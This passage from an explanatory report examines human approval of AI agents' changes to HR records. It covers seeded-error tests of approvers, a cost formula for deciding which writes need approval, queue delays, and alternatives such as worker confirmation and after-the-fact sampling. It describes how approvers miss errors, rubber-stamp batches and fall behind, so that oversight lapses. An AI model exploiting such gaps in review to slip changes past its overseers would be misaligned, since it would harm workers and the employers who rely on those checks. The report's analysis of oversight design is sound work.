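So the result is compatible with a true catch rate from 48% to 85%. At those rates, if the agent makes 20 real errors a month, between three and ten would reach the records. Catching 140 of 200 seeded errors would give the same 70% rate but narrow the interval to between 63% and 76%.

If approvers catch 17 of 20 errors the following month, the employer shouldn't conclude that the new training course worked, because chance alone could easily produce that difference. Pooling several months of results gives a more reliable figure, provided the agent and the approval screen stay the same.

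The overall catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose ten of the 20 seeds were wrong names and dates, and the approvers caught all ten. The other ten were plausible inferred values like Dana's 32 hours, and the approvers caught four. The overall rate is 70%, but the rate for inferred values, which worried the employer most, is 40%, with an interval from 17% to 69%. An employer who can plant only 20 seeds a month should probably make most of them inferred values.

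The employer also has to count the correct proposals that approvers reject, because an approver who rejected everything would catch all 20 seeded errors but would also block every correct change, including pay rises.

There is no good evidence yet on how many seeds (deliberately planted errors) an approval queue needs. Adding 20 to a month with 1,000 proposals and 10 real errors raises the share of wrong proposals from 1% to about 3%, which is still low. A much larger number would waste approvers' time and could lead them to treat real errors as part of the exercise. Approvers should know that seeding happens, but not when. The employer should use individual scores cautiously, because someone who misses two out of four seeds may have been unlucky.

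Seeded errors can't measure how often approvers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. To include those, the employer can have a specialist recheck a random sample of approved changes. Suppose approvers corrected 12 real errors in a month and approved 1,000 changes. The specialist rechecks 200 of the approved changes and finds one error, which suggests about five in all 1,000. The estimated detection rate is then 12 out of 17, or 71%. If the specialist had found two errors, the estimate would be 55%, so this method also needs a large sample.

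The specialist would probably have missed Dana's 32 hours too, since the email doesn't contradict them. Her complaint about the April payslip would reveal the error. HR should trace complaints like hers back to the approval of the change and count them as missed errors.

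## What approval costs and which writes justify it

If approvers catch 60% of an agent's wrong proposals, an employer deciding whether approval is worthwhile has to compare the harm those proposals would have done with the work, delay and errors that approval adds. The most visible addition is reading time, because someone has to open each proposal, compare it with its source and decide. The change also has to wait until that person gets to it. Approvers reject some correct changes too, and a worker may then get a promised raise a month late. After any rejection, somebody has to work out the right value and file a new request.

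Approval can take more time than the agent saved. Typing a new phone number into a form takes about a minute. If the agent fills in the number and a colleague spends two minutes approving it, the employer would have been better off with the form. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, likewise concludes that checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

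### How long checking takes

Hospitals have timed a similar check, in which doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used system logs to time 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in San Diego, 52 of whom received drafts. With drafts, physicians spent about 22% longer reading before they started a reply (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%). In one group, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Drafts did not significantly reduce writing time, and replies were 18% longer.

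*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports separate reading and writing times for 919 replies at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who kept at least about a tenth of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before starting the reply and 74 seconds to write it. Those who chose a blank reply took 34 seconds before starting and 88 seconds to write. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, so the extra reading cancelled out the faster writing. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of messages may have differed.

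Other hospital evidence supports this. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports no significant change in reading or writing time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, describes the measured savings as inconsistent. Drafts from today's models probably need less editing than drafts from 2023 and 2024, but someone still has to read them.

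Checking extracted data against a document is closer to what an HR approver does, and here the AI did save time. In a pilot in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial reports. They took 83.3 seconds per task with 85% accuracy when they could see the AI's answer, and 113.9 seconds with 80% accuracy when they couldn't. The AI's answer helped them find the right place in the report. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that a person took 13 minutes to review the AI's extraction, compared with 36 minutes to extract the data by hand.

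People differ widely in how long they spend on the same kind of check. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute on British social workers who use AI to transcribe and summarise conversations for care records. Some spent a few minutes checking the result and others spent hours. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care, some skimmed the text under extreme time pressure and pasted it into the case system. Parker wants employers to protect the time AI saves so that staff can use it for checking.

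An average time per item can also be misleading when nobody checked every item. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes a tool that sorted more than 50,000 public comments into themes. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per comment, so they can't have read them all. That may be good enough for finding themes, because a few misplaced comments hardly change the overall themes, but every misplaced entry in a personnel record affects a particular worker.

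Across office work generally, Workday (2026) estimates that fixing poor output takes up nearly 40% of the time AI saves employees. Workday, which sells a specialised alternative, attributes the rework to "generic tools".

Faster checking and extra effort don't necessarily help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, similar to the approval screen for Dana's hours. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

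### When the agent outpaces its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The engineers submit code changes in batches called pull requests, which colleagues normally review before the code goes into use. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

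Human reviewers didn't keep up, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review tools took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. After adjustment for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final acceptance than others by the same author in the same month. This correlation doesn't show that AI authorship caused the delay, because the AI may have worked on harder changes.

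Engineers didn't undo a larger share of the changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is only limited reassurance for an HR department, because programmers can run tests on a change after accepting it, whereas HR staff have no test that would reveal that Dana works ten-hour days.

The company kept pace mostly by letting work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to let AI tools review and approve some changes automatically. He and colleagues advise organisations to plan review capacity and decide in advance which changes may skip review. Otherwise, which changes get a careful review will depend on how busy the approvers are, and pay changes may be approved without one.

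### A rule for when approval pays

Approval is worth its cost when the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of checking and waiting:

```
p × d × L  >  c + w

p = probability that a proposed change is wrong
d = detection rate, the share of wrong proposals approvers stop
L = loss if a wrong change reaches the record
c = cost of reviewing one change
w = cost of delaying one change
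```

For example, if a review takes two minutes and the approver's time costs $45 an hour, c is $1.50. With an average delay cost of $0.50, each approval costs $2.00. If approvers catch 60% of errors, which is within the range found in experiments on human approval of agents' actions, and a wrong entry would cost $300, approval saves money when p × 0.6 × $300 is more than $2.00, or when the error rate p is above 1.1%.

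The share of errors that approvers catch matters as much as the loss each error causes. If approvers catch only 30% of errors instead of 60%, the agent has to be wrong twice as often before approval is justified.

The simple rule leaves out wrong rejections and redone work. Let f be the share of correct changes that approvers reject, k the cost of each such rejection, and r the cost of redoing a change that they rightly stopped:

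```
p × d × (L − r)  >  c + w + (1 − p) × f × k
```

The table assumes that redoing a change takes 20 minutes of staff time, so r and k are both $15, and that approvers reject 10% of correct changes. It shows the error rate above which approval saves more than it costs in each case.

| Loss from a wrong entry | Approvers catch 60% | Approvers catch 30% | Approvers catch 60% but reject 10% of correct changes |
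|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 33% | 67% | Never |
| $300 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| $2,000 | 0.17% | 0.33% | 0.29% |

The result is "never" because redoing the change costs $15 and the error costs only $10. Approval might be worthwhile if the approver could correct the value on the spot, which would make r much smaller.

Wrong rejections can cost as much as the reading. If each costs $15 and reviewers reject 10% of correct changes, they add $1.50 per correct change. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 17 seconds longer with the best approval screen than with the plainest, which would cost an employer about 21 cents. People using the best screen also refused more legitimate requests, which would add about 89 cents per correct change. If a wrong change caused a $300 loss, the best screen's higher detection rate would justify these costs only if more than about 1.2%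 of proposals were wrong. HR staff might refuse fewer correct changes than the participants did, since they have less reason to be suspicious.

Benchmark error rates give a rough estimate of p. Claude Fable 5 caused harmful side effects in 1.9% of Styles and Miller's office tasks. If an HR agent made errors at that rate, the simple rule would justify approval for any change where an error costs more than about $175. For GPT-5.4-mini, at 30.3%, the threshold would be $11. An employer that saves money by choosing a cheap model may therefore spend the savings on additional approvals.

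Suppose the agent makes 10,000 writes a month. Reviewing each for two minutes takes 333 hours and costs $15,000, plus $5,000 for the delays. Say 7,000 are minor changes, of which 1% are wrong, and each error costs $10. Reviewing them costs $14,000 and prevents $420 of harm. Another 500 are changes to pay and hours, of which 2% are wrong, and each error costs $2,000. Reviewing these costs $1,000 and prevents $12,000 of harm. On these assumptions, Vale's rule of approving every write protects pay and hours but costs far more than it saves on the minor changes.

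Reviewing minor changes can also make approvers less likely to catch errors in important ones. If a longer queue lowered the detection rate for wrong pay and hours changes from 60% to 50%, one more of the ten wrong changes would get through each month, at a cost of $2,000. The rule omits this effect because it treats each write separately.

The rule compares an agent that needs approval with the same agent working unattended. An employer should also compare the agent and its approver with a person who enters the change directly. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) says that comparison should include exception handling, rework and recovery from errors, because saving one person time may only move the work to someone else.

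### Waiting for an approver

An approver who takes two minutes per change can handle 30 an hour. With 24 arriving each hour, it might seem that nothing would have to wait long. But changes don't arrive at regular intervals, and some take longer to review than others. Under the simplest standard model of a queue with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from arrival to decision is one hour divided by the gap between the approver's capacity and the arrival rate:

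```
24 arrivals an hour:    60 / (30 − 24)    = 10 minutes
28.5 arrivals an hour:  60 / (30 − 28.5)  = 40 minutes
```

About 19% more work quadruples the wait. At 30 arrivals an hour, the queue would keep growing. It would also keep growing at 24 an hour if the approver read more carefully and took two and a half minutes per change, because capacity would then fall to 24 an hour. An employer that wants closer reading therefore has to provide more approvers or send them fewer changes.

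Two approvers who each reviewed changes for 160 hours a month could handle 9,600 writes, so at 10,000 writes a month the backlog would grow by 400 a month. Real arrivals also bunch together more than in the model. If an annual pay round produces 300 proposals at nine in the morning, one approver needs ten hours to clear them.

The cost of a delay depends on the change and when it arrives. A forty-minute delay makes no difference to an address change that takes effect next month, but a raise that misses the payroll deadline by five minutes may reach the worker a month late. The assumed average of $0.50 per change could come from 10,000 changes in which 50 missed deadlines cost $100 each and the other delays cost nothing. Approvers should therefore handle changes in order of deadline rather than arrival.

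Workday also promises US federal agencies shorter waits. Agencies use personnel action requests to process hires, promotions, pay changes and departures, and Workday plans to sell an agent that automates much of this work. In FedScoop's *Workday Government has Trump’s HR overhaul in mind*, Lynn Martin, who runs Workday's government business, estimates that each step now takes 44 days and that the agent could cut this to almost a third. These are the vendor's own estimates, and no agency has used the agent yet. Workday expects to release it in March 2027.

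In its announcement, Workday (2026) gives somewhat different figures. It reports that routine actions take 22 to 45 days on average and that the agent would cut this by up to 60%, to about 9 to 18 days. Workday estimates, based on the Department of Energy's volume, that an agency with 10,000 employees and about 5,000 actions a month could save 64,000 hours of work and $3.56 million a year.

That works out to a little over an hour of work saved per action. Workday also promises human oversight at every critical step. If this meant one two-minute approval per action, approvals would take 2,000 hours a year, or about 3% of the hours saved. Waiting could matter much more. If a process had five successive approvals and each request sat in someone's inbox for two days, approval alone would take ten days.

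### What counts as a loss

L has to include harm to the worker as well as the employer's own losses. Otherwise, a mistake that left Dana's pay $1,000 a month short would count as a gain of $1,000 a month if she never noticed. Once the employer has paid Dana the missing $2,000, L no longer includes that sum, but it still includes any harm the late payment caused.

Suppose fixing Dana's hours takes four hours of HR and payroll time ($180), her landlord charges a $70 late fee, and she spends $50 worth of her own time on the problem, for a total loss of $300. The wrong hours might also end her health cover. If one in 50 such errors left a worker without cover for an $85,000 hospital stay, this would add $1,700 on average and bring the loss to $2,000. An employer that estimates L from the last few errors it fixed will probably miss a rare consequence like this, even though it can account for most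 of the loss.

The loss also depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. Suppose an error costs $100 to fix and does $200 of harm a month. The total is $300 if the worker spots it on the first monthly payslip, and $2,000 if it goes unnoticed for nine and a half months. Overpayments tend to last longer than underpayments because the worker has less reason to look for or report them.

Some fields look harmless but affect other things, such as tax withholding. Suppose a remote worker earning $5,000 a month moves to Kansas City, Kansas, and the agent records Kansas City, Missouri. Payroll may then withhold tax for the wrong state. Kansas City, Missouri, also taxes its residents' earnings at 1%, which would take another $50 a month from her pay. She would still get her post if the street and postcode were right, so she might not notice the error until she filed her tax return.

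A date of birth can affect pension rights and insurance premiums, and a job code can determine whether someone gets overtime pay. The line manager field needs particular care because it may control who can see a worker's pay and who approves later changes, so a wrong entry could send those changes to the wrong approver.

A list of sensitive fields will miss some of these effects. The system could also use the trial calculation that supplies the pay and benefits figures on the approval screen to select which changes need approval. An address change that affects nothing else could go through without approval, while one that alters a tax deduction would go to an approver.

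### Harms that money measures badly

Some social workers in Parker's account found that the AI had falsely reported suicidal thoughts. A similar false entry in a personnel record might not reduce the worker's pay, but colleagues could treat her differently for years. An employer could estimate this harm at $500 or $50,000 and would have little evidence for either figure.

It is often easier to work out how much harm an error must do to justify approval than to estimate the harm directly. Suppose that 1% of an agent's draft warnings are unfounded, that reviewing a warning takes ten minutes, and that approvers catch 60% of the unfounded ones. Each review costs $7.50 and the delay another $0.50. Approval is then worth its cost if an unfounded warning does more than $1,333 of harm. Most people could say whether being wrongly disciplined is worse than losing $1,333, even if they couldn't put an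 exact price on it.

The same loss doesn't hurt everyone equally. A $70 late fee that is a nuisance to a director may be a week's food for a cleaner. If the employer values an hour of lost time at each worker's wage, the formula will protect well-paid staff better, even though they can usually absorb a mistake more easily. Using the same amounts for everyone avoids this.

The harm from bias is hard to assess one entry at a time, because each slightly unfair sentence may seem to matter little even though hundreds of them together affect who gets promoted. So the employer also has to compare entries across groups of workers.

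Emergency contacts are another difficult case. A wrong number may do no harm for years, until a hospital needs to reach the worker's family. The expected loss is small because emergencies at work are rare, but the worker can check the number in a few seconds.

For harms like these, an employer can require approval for certain writes regardless of the formula's result. The law requires approval in some cases, such as when an inferred value would cut a worker's pay in the EU without any other human involvement.

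### Which writes to approve

Wu and colleagues suggest giving AI more freedom when a qualified person can easily inspect the output, when somebody can correct an error before it does serious harm, and when the stakes are limited. The table applies similar criteria to eleven kinds of write. The losses are assumptions. Each percentage is the error rate above which approval saves more than it costs under the simple rule, assuming that review and delay cost $2.00 and reviewers catch 60% of errors.

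| Write | Origin of the value | Assumed loss and break-even error rate | Can someone undo it? | Who would notice an error? | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Worker typed it | $10 (33%) | Yes, in a minute | The worker or the next caller | No |
| Leave balance | Fixed rule | $50 (6.7%) | Yes, by rerunning the rule | The worker, when booking leave | No |
| Home address | Worker typed it | $10 (33%), or $300 (1.1%) if tax changes | The address easily, the tax more slowly | The worker, perhaps not until the tax return | Only if it changes tax or benefits |
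| Start date | Copied from a signed contract | $300 (1.1%) | Yes, especially before the first payday | Anyone who checks the contract | Depends on the measured error rate |
| Line manager | Copied from a reorganisation plan | $1,000 (0.33%) | The entry, but not what the wrong manager has seen | The managers, probably within days | Yes |
| Bank details | The worker, or a thief posing as the worker | $5,000 (0.07%) | Often not after payday | The worker, on payday | Yes, after contacting the worker separately |
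| Base pay | Copied from a manager's request | $2,000 (0.17%) | Yes, but recovering overpayments is hard | An underpaid worker soon, an overpaid one maybe never | Yes |
| Weekly hours | Inferred from an email | $2,000 (0.17%) | The pay, but perhaps not lapsed health cover | The worker, on the next payslip | Yes |
| Skill | Inferred from project messages | $300 (1.1%) | The entry, but not a missed promotion | Often nobody | Yes, by someone who knows the work |
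| Review text | Inferred from messages and feedback | $2,000 (0.17%) | Only partly, because people remember it | The worker, perhaps months later | Yes, by the manager whose view it states |
| Written warning | Drafted from attendance or conduct records | $5,000 (0.07%) | Only partly | The worker, on receiving it | Yes |

Whether a write needs approval should depend as much on where the value came from as on which field it changes. If the agent takes a phone number from an email signature, it may pick up a colleague's number from further down the thread, so the exemption in the first row shouldn't cover that write.

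Two minutes is also too short for some of these writes. If a manager needs ten minutes to compare a paragraph of review text with its sources, the break-even rate for a $2,000 loss rises from 0.17% to 0.67%. If the manager catches only 20% of the false statements, the rate rises further, to 2%. Approval may still be worth the cost, because an agent drawing conclusions about someone's attitude could easily be wrong more often than that. But most of the false statements would still reach the record, so the manager's approval would do little to protect the worker.

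Exempting easy writes from approval may also make future approvers less capable. Wu and colleagues point out that junior staff learn to judge difficult cases by doing the routine, easily checked tasks that employers are most likely to give to AI. An HR assistant who has never processed an ordinary change of hours may not know to ask how long Dana's working days are. New approvers could work through some routine changes as training, including changes the formula would exempt.

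If an agent infers ten skills for each of 2,000 workers, approving them at two minutes each takes 667 hours. By the formula, this is worth doing at an error rate of 5%, since each approval prevents $9 of harm on average and costs $2. An employer who can't spare the time can leave the skills out of the record instead of adding them unchecked.

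## Alternatives to approving each write in advance

An employer that can't spare 667 hours to approve 20,000 inferred skills could instead ask workers to confirm their own, store the inferences outside the official record, or add them all to the record immediately and recheck a few hundred. These options differ most in what happens when nobody responds, which is common in a busy company.

| Option | When the change takes effect | If nobody responds |
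|---|---|---|
| Draft queue | When someone accepts it, perhaps along with many others | The record stays the same |
| Confirmation by the worker | When the worker accepts it | The record stays the same |
| Delayed write | When the time for objections runs out | The change goes through |
| Automatic check | As soon as it passes | The change goes through |
| Separate store | Never, unless someone moves it into the record | The entry expires |
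| Immediate write, sampled later | At once | The change stands |

### Draft queues and batches

A draft queue holds AI-prepared entries until someone edits, accepts or discards them. ServiceNow's *Add or discard multiple skills with skill sensing* describes one for training courses. A language model suggests the skills each course teaches, and an administrator can accept or reject any number of suggestions at once. The software deletes suggestions left undecided for six months.

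A queue of drafts is an approval gate if no draft has any effect until an authorised person accepts it, and everything about building a gate then applies to the queue. An employer can check this by looking at which other programs use the drafts. Oracle's *New AI Agent for Job Skills Enrichment* describes an agent that suggests skills for job profiles, which set out what each job requires. Employees don't see a suggestion until an administrator approves it, but the employer can let the software use unreviewed suggestions when it recommends training. If it does, the queue is weaker than a gate, because an employee might get a course recommendation based on a skill that nobody has accepted.

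A queue improves on a plain gate when the approver can edit, and it works well for review text. A manager can change "struggles to meet deadlines" to "missed two deadlines in May" instead of rejecting a whole review over one sentence. The manager still has to read everything, so approval takes nearly as much effort as with a gate, but less work has to be redone.

Batch acceptance saves time mostly because approvers skip the reading. If each of 40 entries in a queue has a 2% chance of being wrong, the batch has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. Reading all 40 at ten seconds each takes almost seven minutes, so an approver who accepts the batch after 20 seconds has probably read only two or three, though the log will still show 40 approvals by a named person.

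Batches are safer when every entry comes from the same document. If a reorganisation plan moves 40 people to a new manager, the approver can compare the batch with the plan and will notice if the manager is wrong, but may not notice that one of the 40 is the wrong Maria Santos. The software could help by limiting each batch to one kind of change and requiring the approver to open any entry with an inferred value.

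SAP's customers can also confirm entries in bulk. SAP's *Assisted Skill Recommendations Using Continuous Performance Management Data* explains how an administrator runs a scheduled job that changes skills in the company's skills library from "inferred" to "confirmed". The library only determines which skill names staff can choose from, so a bad entry there does much less harm than a false skill on somebody's profile.

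### Asking the worker

Workers can confirm facts about themselves faster than anyone else. If a worker takes ten seconds to decide whether they know a programming language, 2,000 workers can check ten skills each in a total of 56 hours, compared with 667 hours for an approver who has to look each one up. Workers will also catch skills that belong to a colleague with the same name.

Employees are less reliable at correcting errors that flatter them. TechWolf, which sells software for inferring skills, reports a trial with Workday's own staff in which more than 600 employees accepted 91% of the skills it suggested. That figure doesn't show how many of the skills they had. For example, someone who took two weeks of Spanish lessons may accept "Spanish" as a skill.

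One remedy is to have the worker and the manager decide different things. In SAP's *Describing the Growth Portfolio*, the worker decides whether to add a recommended skill, and the employer can set a rule that requires the manager to approve the worker's rating of their own proficiency. The employer can limit this rule to skills that matter for the worker's job, so that a warehouse supervisor's self-rating in photography, for example, doesn't need approval.

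Asking the worker to confirm a change works for skills, addresses, emergency contacts and the factual part of a change in hours, but not for a bonus or a written warning.

### Where an inferred skill appears first

Microsoft, Workday and SAP all infer skills from data about a worker's activities or career. They differ in whether anyone sees the result before the worker agrees to it.

| Product and route | On the profile before the worker confirms it? | Who can see it at that stage? |
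|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default settings | Yes, in grey | Colleagues throughout the organisation |
| Workday, suggestions | No, only on the worker's editing screen | The worker, and staff with permission to report on suggestions |
| Workday, mass population | Yes | The worker, and staff with permission to view workers' skills |
| SAP, recommendations | Only as a recommendation in the worker's portfolio | The worker. Managers' access is unclear |

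Microsoft's software draws on what people do at work to tag them with skills. Microsoft explains that someone who writes a document on front-end development might get the tags "React" and "Angular" because those skills match the content. A project manager who can't program might get the same tags for writing the same document.

According to Microsoft's *Privacy, sharing, and access controls in People Skills*, a skill the worker has confirmed appears in blue with a checkmark, while an unconfirmed one is grey. That helps only readers who know what the colours mean. By default, other Microsoft products, including the Copilot assistant and dashboards for leaders, also receive the skills. Unconfirmed skills also go to Viva Insights, Microsoft's workplace analytics product, if the employer turns on sharing with it. Workers can opt out of all this. The employer can make inference opt-in or switch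 it off, which Microsoft suggests where a works council requires it.

Workday normally suggests skills and waits for the worker to act on them. Workday's *Concept: Skills Verification* describes a list of up to ten suggestions, drawn from sources such as job history, projects, courses and public feedback, on the screen where workers edit their skills. Workday's *Setup Considerations: Skills Cloud* lists a permission that lets other users report on these suggestions, so they are not entirely private.

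Administrators can also add skills without each worker's prior approval. In Workday's *Steps: Set Up Mass Populate Skills for Workers*, an administrator chooses a group of workers, and the system adds up to 20 suggested skills to each profile. The administrator has to tick a box to confirm that they understand the action can't be undone. Workers get a notification and can remove any skill they don't want, so each worker has to correct their own profile.

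SAP shows an inferred skill as a recommendation, which the employee can add or reject. Managers can view and edit their team's portfolios, but it is unclear from SAP's training material whether they can also see recommendations the employee hasn't accepted. An employer can check by logging in to a test account with manager access.

SAP's software has a second, less obvious route. When someone sets up an internal project assignment, SAP's AI recommends skills to attach to it. *Exploring Integrations with Talent Intelligence Hub*, from SAP, describes how the software automatically adds those attached skills to a worker's portfolio once they complete the assignment, if they aren't already there. So a person has accepted each skill as relevant to the assignment, but nobody has judged whether this worker has it.

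### Writing unless the worker objects

With a delayed write, the system notifies the worker of exactly what will change and when, then makes the change unless the worker objects in time. Silence counts as consent, unlike in Creatio, where it counts as refusal. Workday's mass population is a weaker version because the worker learns about the skills only after they are on the profile.

Errors can get through at each step. If 70% of workers read the notice, 80% of those recognise the error and 90% of those object, the system stops about half of the errors. The rest won't be spread evenly across the workforce, because someone on sick leave, or a cleaner who never opens a company email account, is less likely to object than an office worker.

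The wording matters a great deal. Dana would learn almost nothing from "Your working pattern has been updated", but would very likely reply within the hour to "From 1 March your weekly hours fall from 40 to 32 and your monthly pay from $5,000 to $4,000". An objection should stop the change automatically, because if it only opened a case for HR, the deadline could pass while the case was waiting.

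Delayed writes take little staff time but hold up every change, including correct ones. They suit values that the worker knows and cares about, such as leave dates and working hours, if there is time before the next payroll run. They don't work for overpayments, because the worker may choose not to report them. Where the law requires human involvement, as with inferred pay cuts in the EU, a person must still approve the change in addition to notifying the worker.

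### Automatic checks

A fixed rule can compare a start date with the signed contract, reject a duplicate bonus or hold any pay change above 10%. After setup, it costs almost nothing per write and applies the same check every time. But it lets through wrong values that look normal. Dana's 32 hours would pass any sensible range check, since plenty of people work 32 hours. Searching the email for the number, as Dana's approval screen does, would have caught the error.

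A second AI model can check things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a review sentence follows from the feedback it cites. Huang and Zhou describe three kinds of critic: the same model with a different prompt, another model, and a tool such as a calculator. They cite research showing that language models can't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, and that critics with tools consistently do better than models criticising their own work unaided.

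A second model used to check the agent's writes may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 writes, and the checker catches 90% of errors in a test. If it did as well in real use, two errors would get through. But if ten of the 20 came from ambiguous emails that mislead both models, the checker would miss those ten and one of the rest, so 11 would get through. The checker is much more useful when it has evidence the agent lacked. Given only the manager's email, it could easily make the same eight-hour assumption, but if it also had the March rota, which shows Dana on ten-hour shifts, it could find the contradiction.

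Some products use a confidence score to decide which entries a person reviews. Oracle lets the employer set two thresholds for its job profile agent. The system automatically adds skills that reach the higher threshold, holds those between the two for review and drops the rest. The score reflects how relevant a skill is to the job, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of such suggestions are right. An employer could check how often they are right by reviewing a sample from just above the higher threshold, which would contain the lowest-scoring skills added without review.

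### Keeping inferences outside the record

An employer can keep AI inferences in a separate store, where each entry has a source, a date, an expiry date and the label "AI inference, not confirmed". Payroll and promotion panels then can't mistake an inference for an established fact, and wrong guesses eventually expire even if nobody notices them. The store costs little to run. It suits inferred skills and other inferences used for suggestions, such as which course or mentor to offer.

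A separate store does not stop people who can see it from believing what it contains. If a manager checks it before every promotion, it becomes a second personnel file with lower standards than the first.

Expiry has to apply to copies of the data too. When an employer stops sharing skills data with Viva Insights, the data already shared stays there. Switching off Microsoft's skills features for a worker permanently deletes that worker's skills data, including skills the worker had confirmed. Microsoft typically recalculates its inferences every 30 days, but this differs from expiry because a wrong skill could return if the document that led to it is still there.

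The EU and Massachusetts rules on access and correction can still apply to an inference kept outside the official record, and deleting an entry after six months could break California's four-year retention rule. If a retention duty applies, the employer should hide the entry from view at expiry and keep a locked copy for as long as the law requires.

### Writing first and checking a sample

The cheapest option for routine changes is to let the agent write immediately and have a specialist recheck a random sample. The specialist can use the sample to estimate how many errors there are and detect when something has gone wrong with the agent, but any errors found are already in the record.

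A sample with no errors still leaves room for some. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 randomly chosen writes are all correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

Shortcut for samples above 30:  3 / n = 3 / 300 = 1%
```

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For an employer with 10,000 writes a month, a sample of 300 with no errors found is compatible with up to about 100 wrong entries, or 1%. This assumes that the specialist notices every error in the sample. If specialists catch only 60%, the bound rises to 1.7%. To check inferred values like Dana's 32 hours, the specialist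 also has to ask the people concerned.

The average also obscures the error rate for important writes. If 500 of the 10,000 writes are changes to pay and hours, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate for such changes could be as high as 18%. An employer that wants a more precise estimate has to sample these changes separately.

Rare, costly errors are even harder to catch by sampling. Suppose one write in 2,000 causes a loss of $20,000, perhaps by ending someone's health cover. Five such errors a month would cost $100,000. A random sample of 300 writes would miss all five 86% of the time, and management would read that the specialist had found nothing wrong. The employer would have to check about 6,000 writes to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors.

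*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious bound can backfire when it is used in a later decision. An employer would run this risk by multiplying the 1% bound by the loss from an error and treating the result as the expected loss. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the event and using the full range of likely rates. Suppose the employer knows that its model errs in about 2% of similar tasks and gives this the weight of 100 earlier writes, two of them wrong. After 300 correct writes, its estimated error rate is two in 400, or 0.5%.

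Even an estimate that assumes no prior knowledge of the error rate depends on a choice of starting assumption. One common method treats every possible error rate as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 0.33% after the same 300 writes. Another method, also meant to be neutral, gives 0.17%. Under the cost formula, requiring approval for pay changes breaks even at an error rate of 0.17%, so the two methods would lead to different advice.

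The US government has long faced a similar choice when paying its bills. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, requires agencies to examine vouchers before paying them. According to GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), agencies could at that time check only a sample of vouchers for amounts up to $2,500. The Defense Department's payment service asked to exceed that limit, expecting to save about $4.2 million a year. GAO refused because the request didn't justify the expected savings or make clear how the plan would protect the government's interest.

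GAO was more receptive when another agency wanted to sample utility bills after paying them. The agency could deduct any overcharge from the next bill, which GAO considered important in judging the risk. HR can similarly correct a leave balance the next month. Later correction works less well for base pay, because an underpaid worker may already have missed a rent payment. Nor can a later correction offset a false statement that a promotion panel has already read.

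According to GAO's *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling*, a valid plan matches the amount of checking to the risk and draws its sample from all the invoices that don't get a full check. An employer could similarly check every large pay change and a sample of the small ones.

### Moving a write type from approval to sampling

Suppose an employer wants to stop approving start dates that its agent copies from signed contracts. If each error costs $300, the break-even error rate under the cost formula is 1.1%.

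1. Define the write type by its field and its source. "Start dates from signed contracts" is narrow enough. "Start dates" would also let in dates the agent guessed from an email.
2. Decide in advance how many correct writes to require. Dividing 3 by the break-even rate gives 270. If the employer is willing to accept one error, it needs about 430.
3. While approval continues, have a specialist compare a random sample of proposals with the contracts. They should check what the agent proposed, before any correction by the approver, since those corrections will stop when approval does. At two minutes each, 270 comparisons take nine hours.
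4. If the sample passes, let one department's start dates go through unattended for two payroll runs, then extend this to the others.
5. Recheck a random sample every month, and trace every complaint about a start date back to the write.
6. Give the permission an end date, so that approval returns unless somebody renews it.

The number in the second step has to stay fixed. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing 300 correct writes in a row. If the employer tests it on 300 new writes every month until it completes a test without an error, the agent has a 45% chance of passing within a year.

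Some events should bring approval back without a meeting.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new instructions or tools for the agent | Approve every write of this type until a new sample passes |
| A new data source, such as a different contract template | Approve writes from that source |
| A serious error, however it came to light | Restore approval at once and recheck writes of this type back to the last clean sample |
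| More errors in the monthly sample than the plan allows | The same |
| A rise in complaints or corrections | Enlarge the sample, and restore approval if it confirms the problem |

A new model belongs on the list even when it is better overall, because the old sample came from a different model. An employer that buys its agent from a vendor therefore needs the vendor to announce model changes in advance. Changes to bank details should probably always require approval in advance, because a clean record only shows how the agent handled past requests, and a thief who learns that nobody checks the changes will send different kinds of requests.

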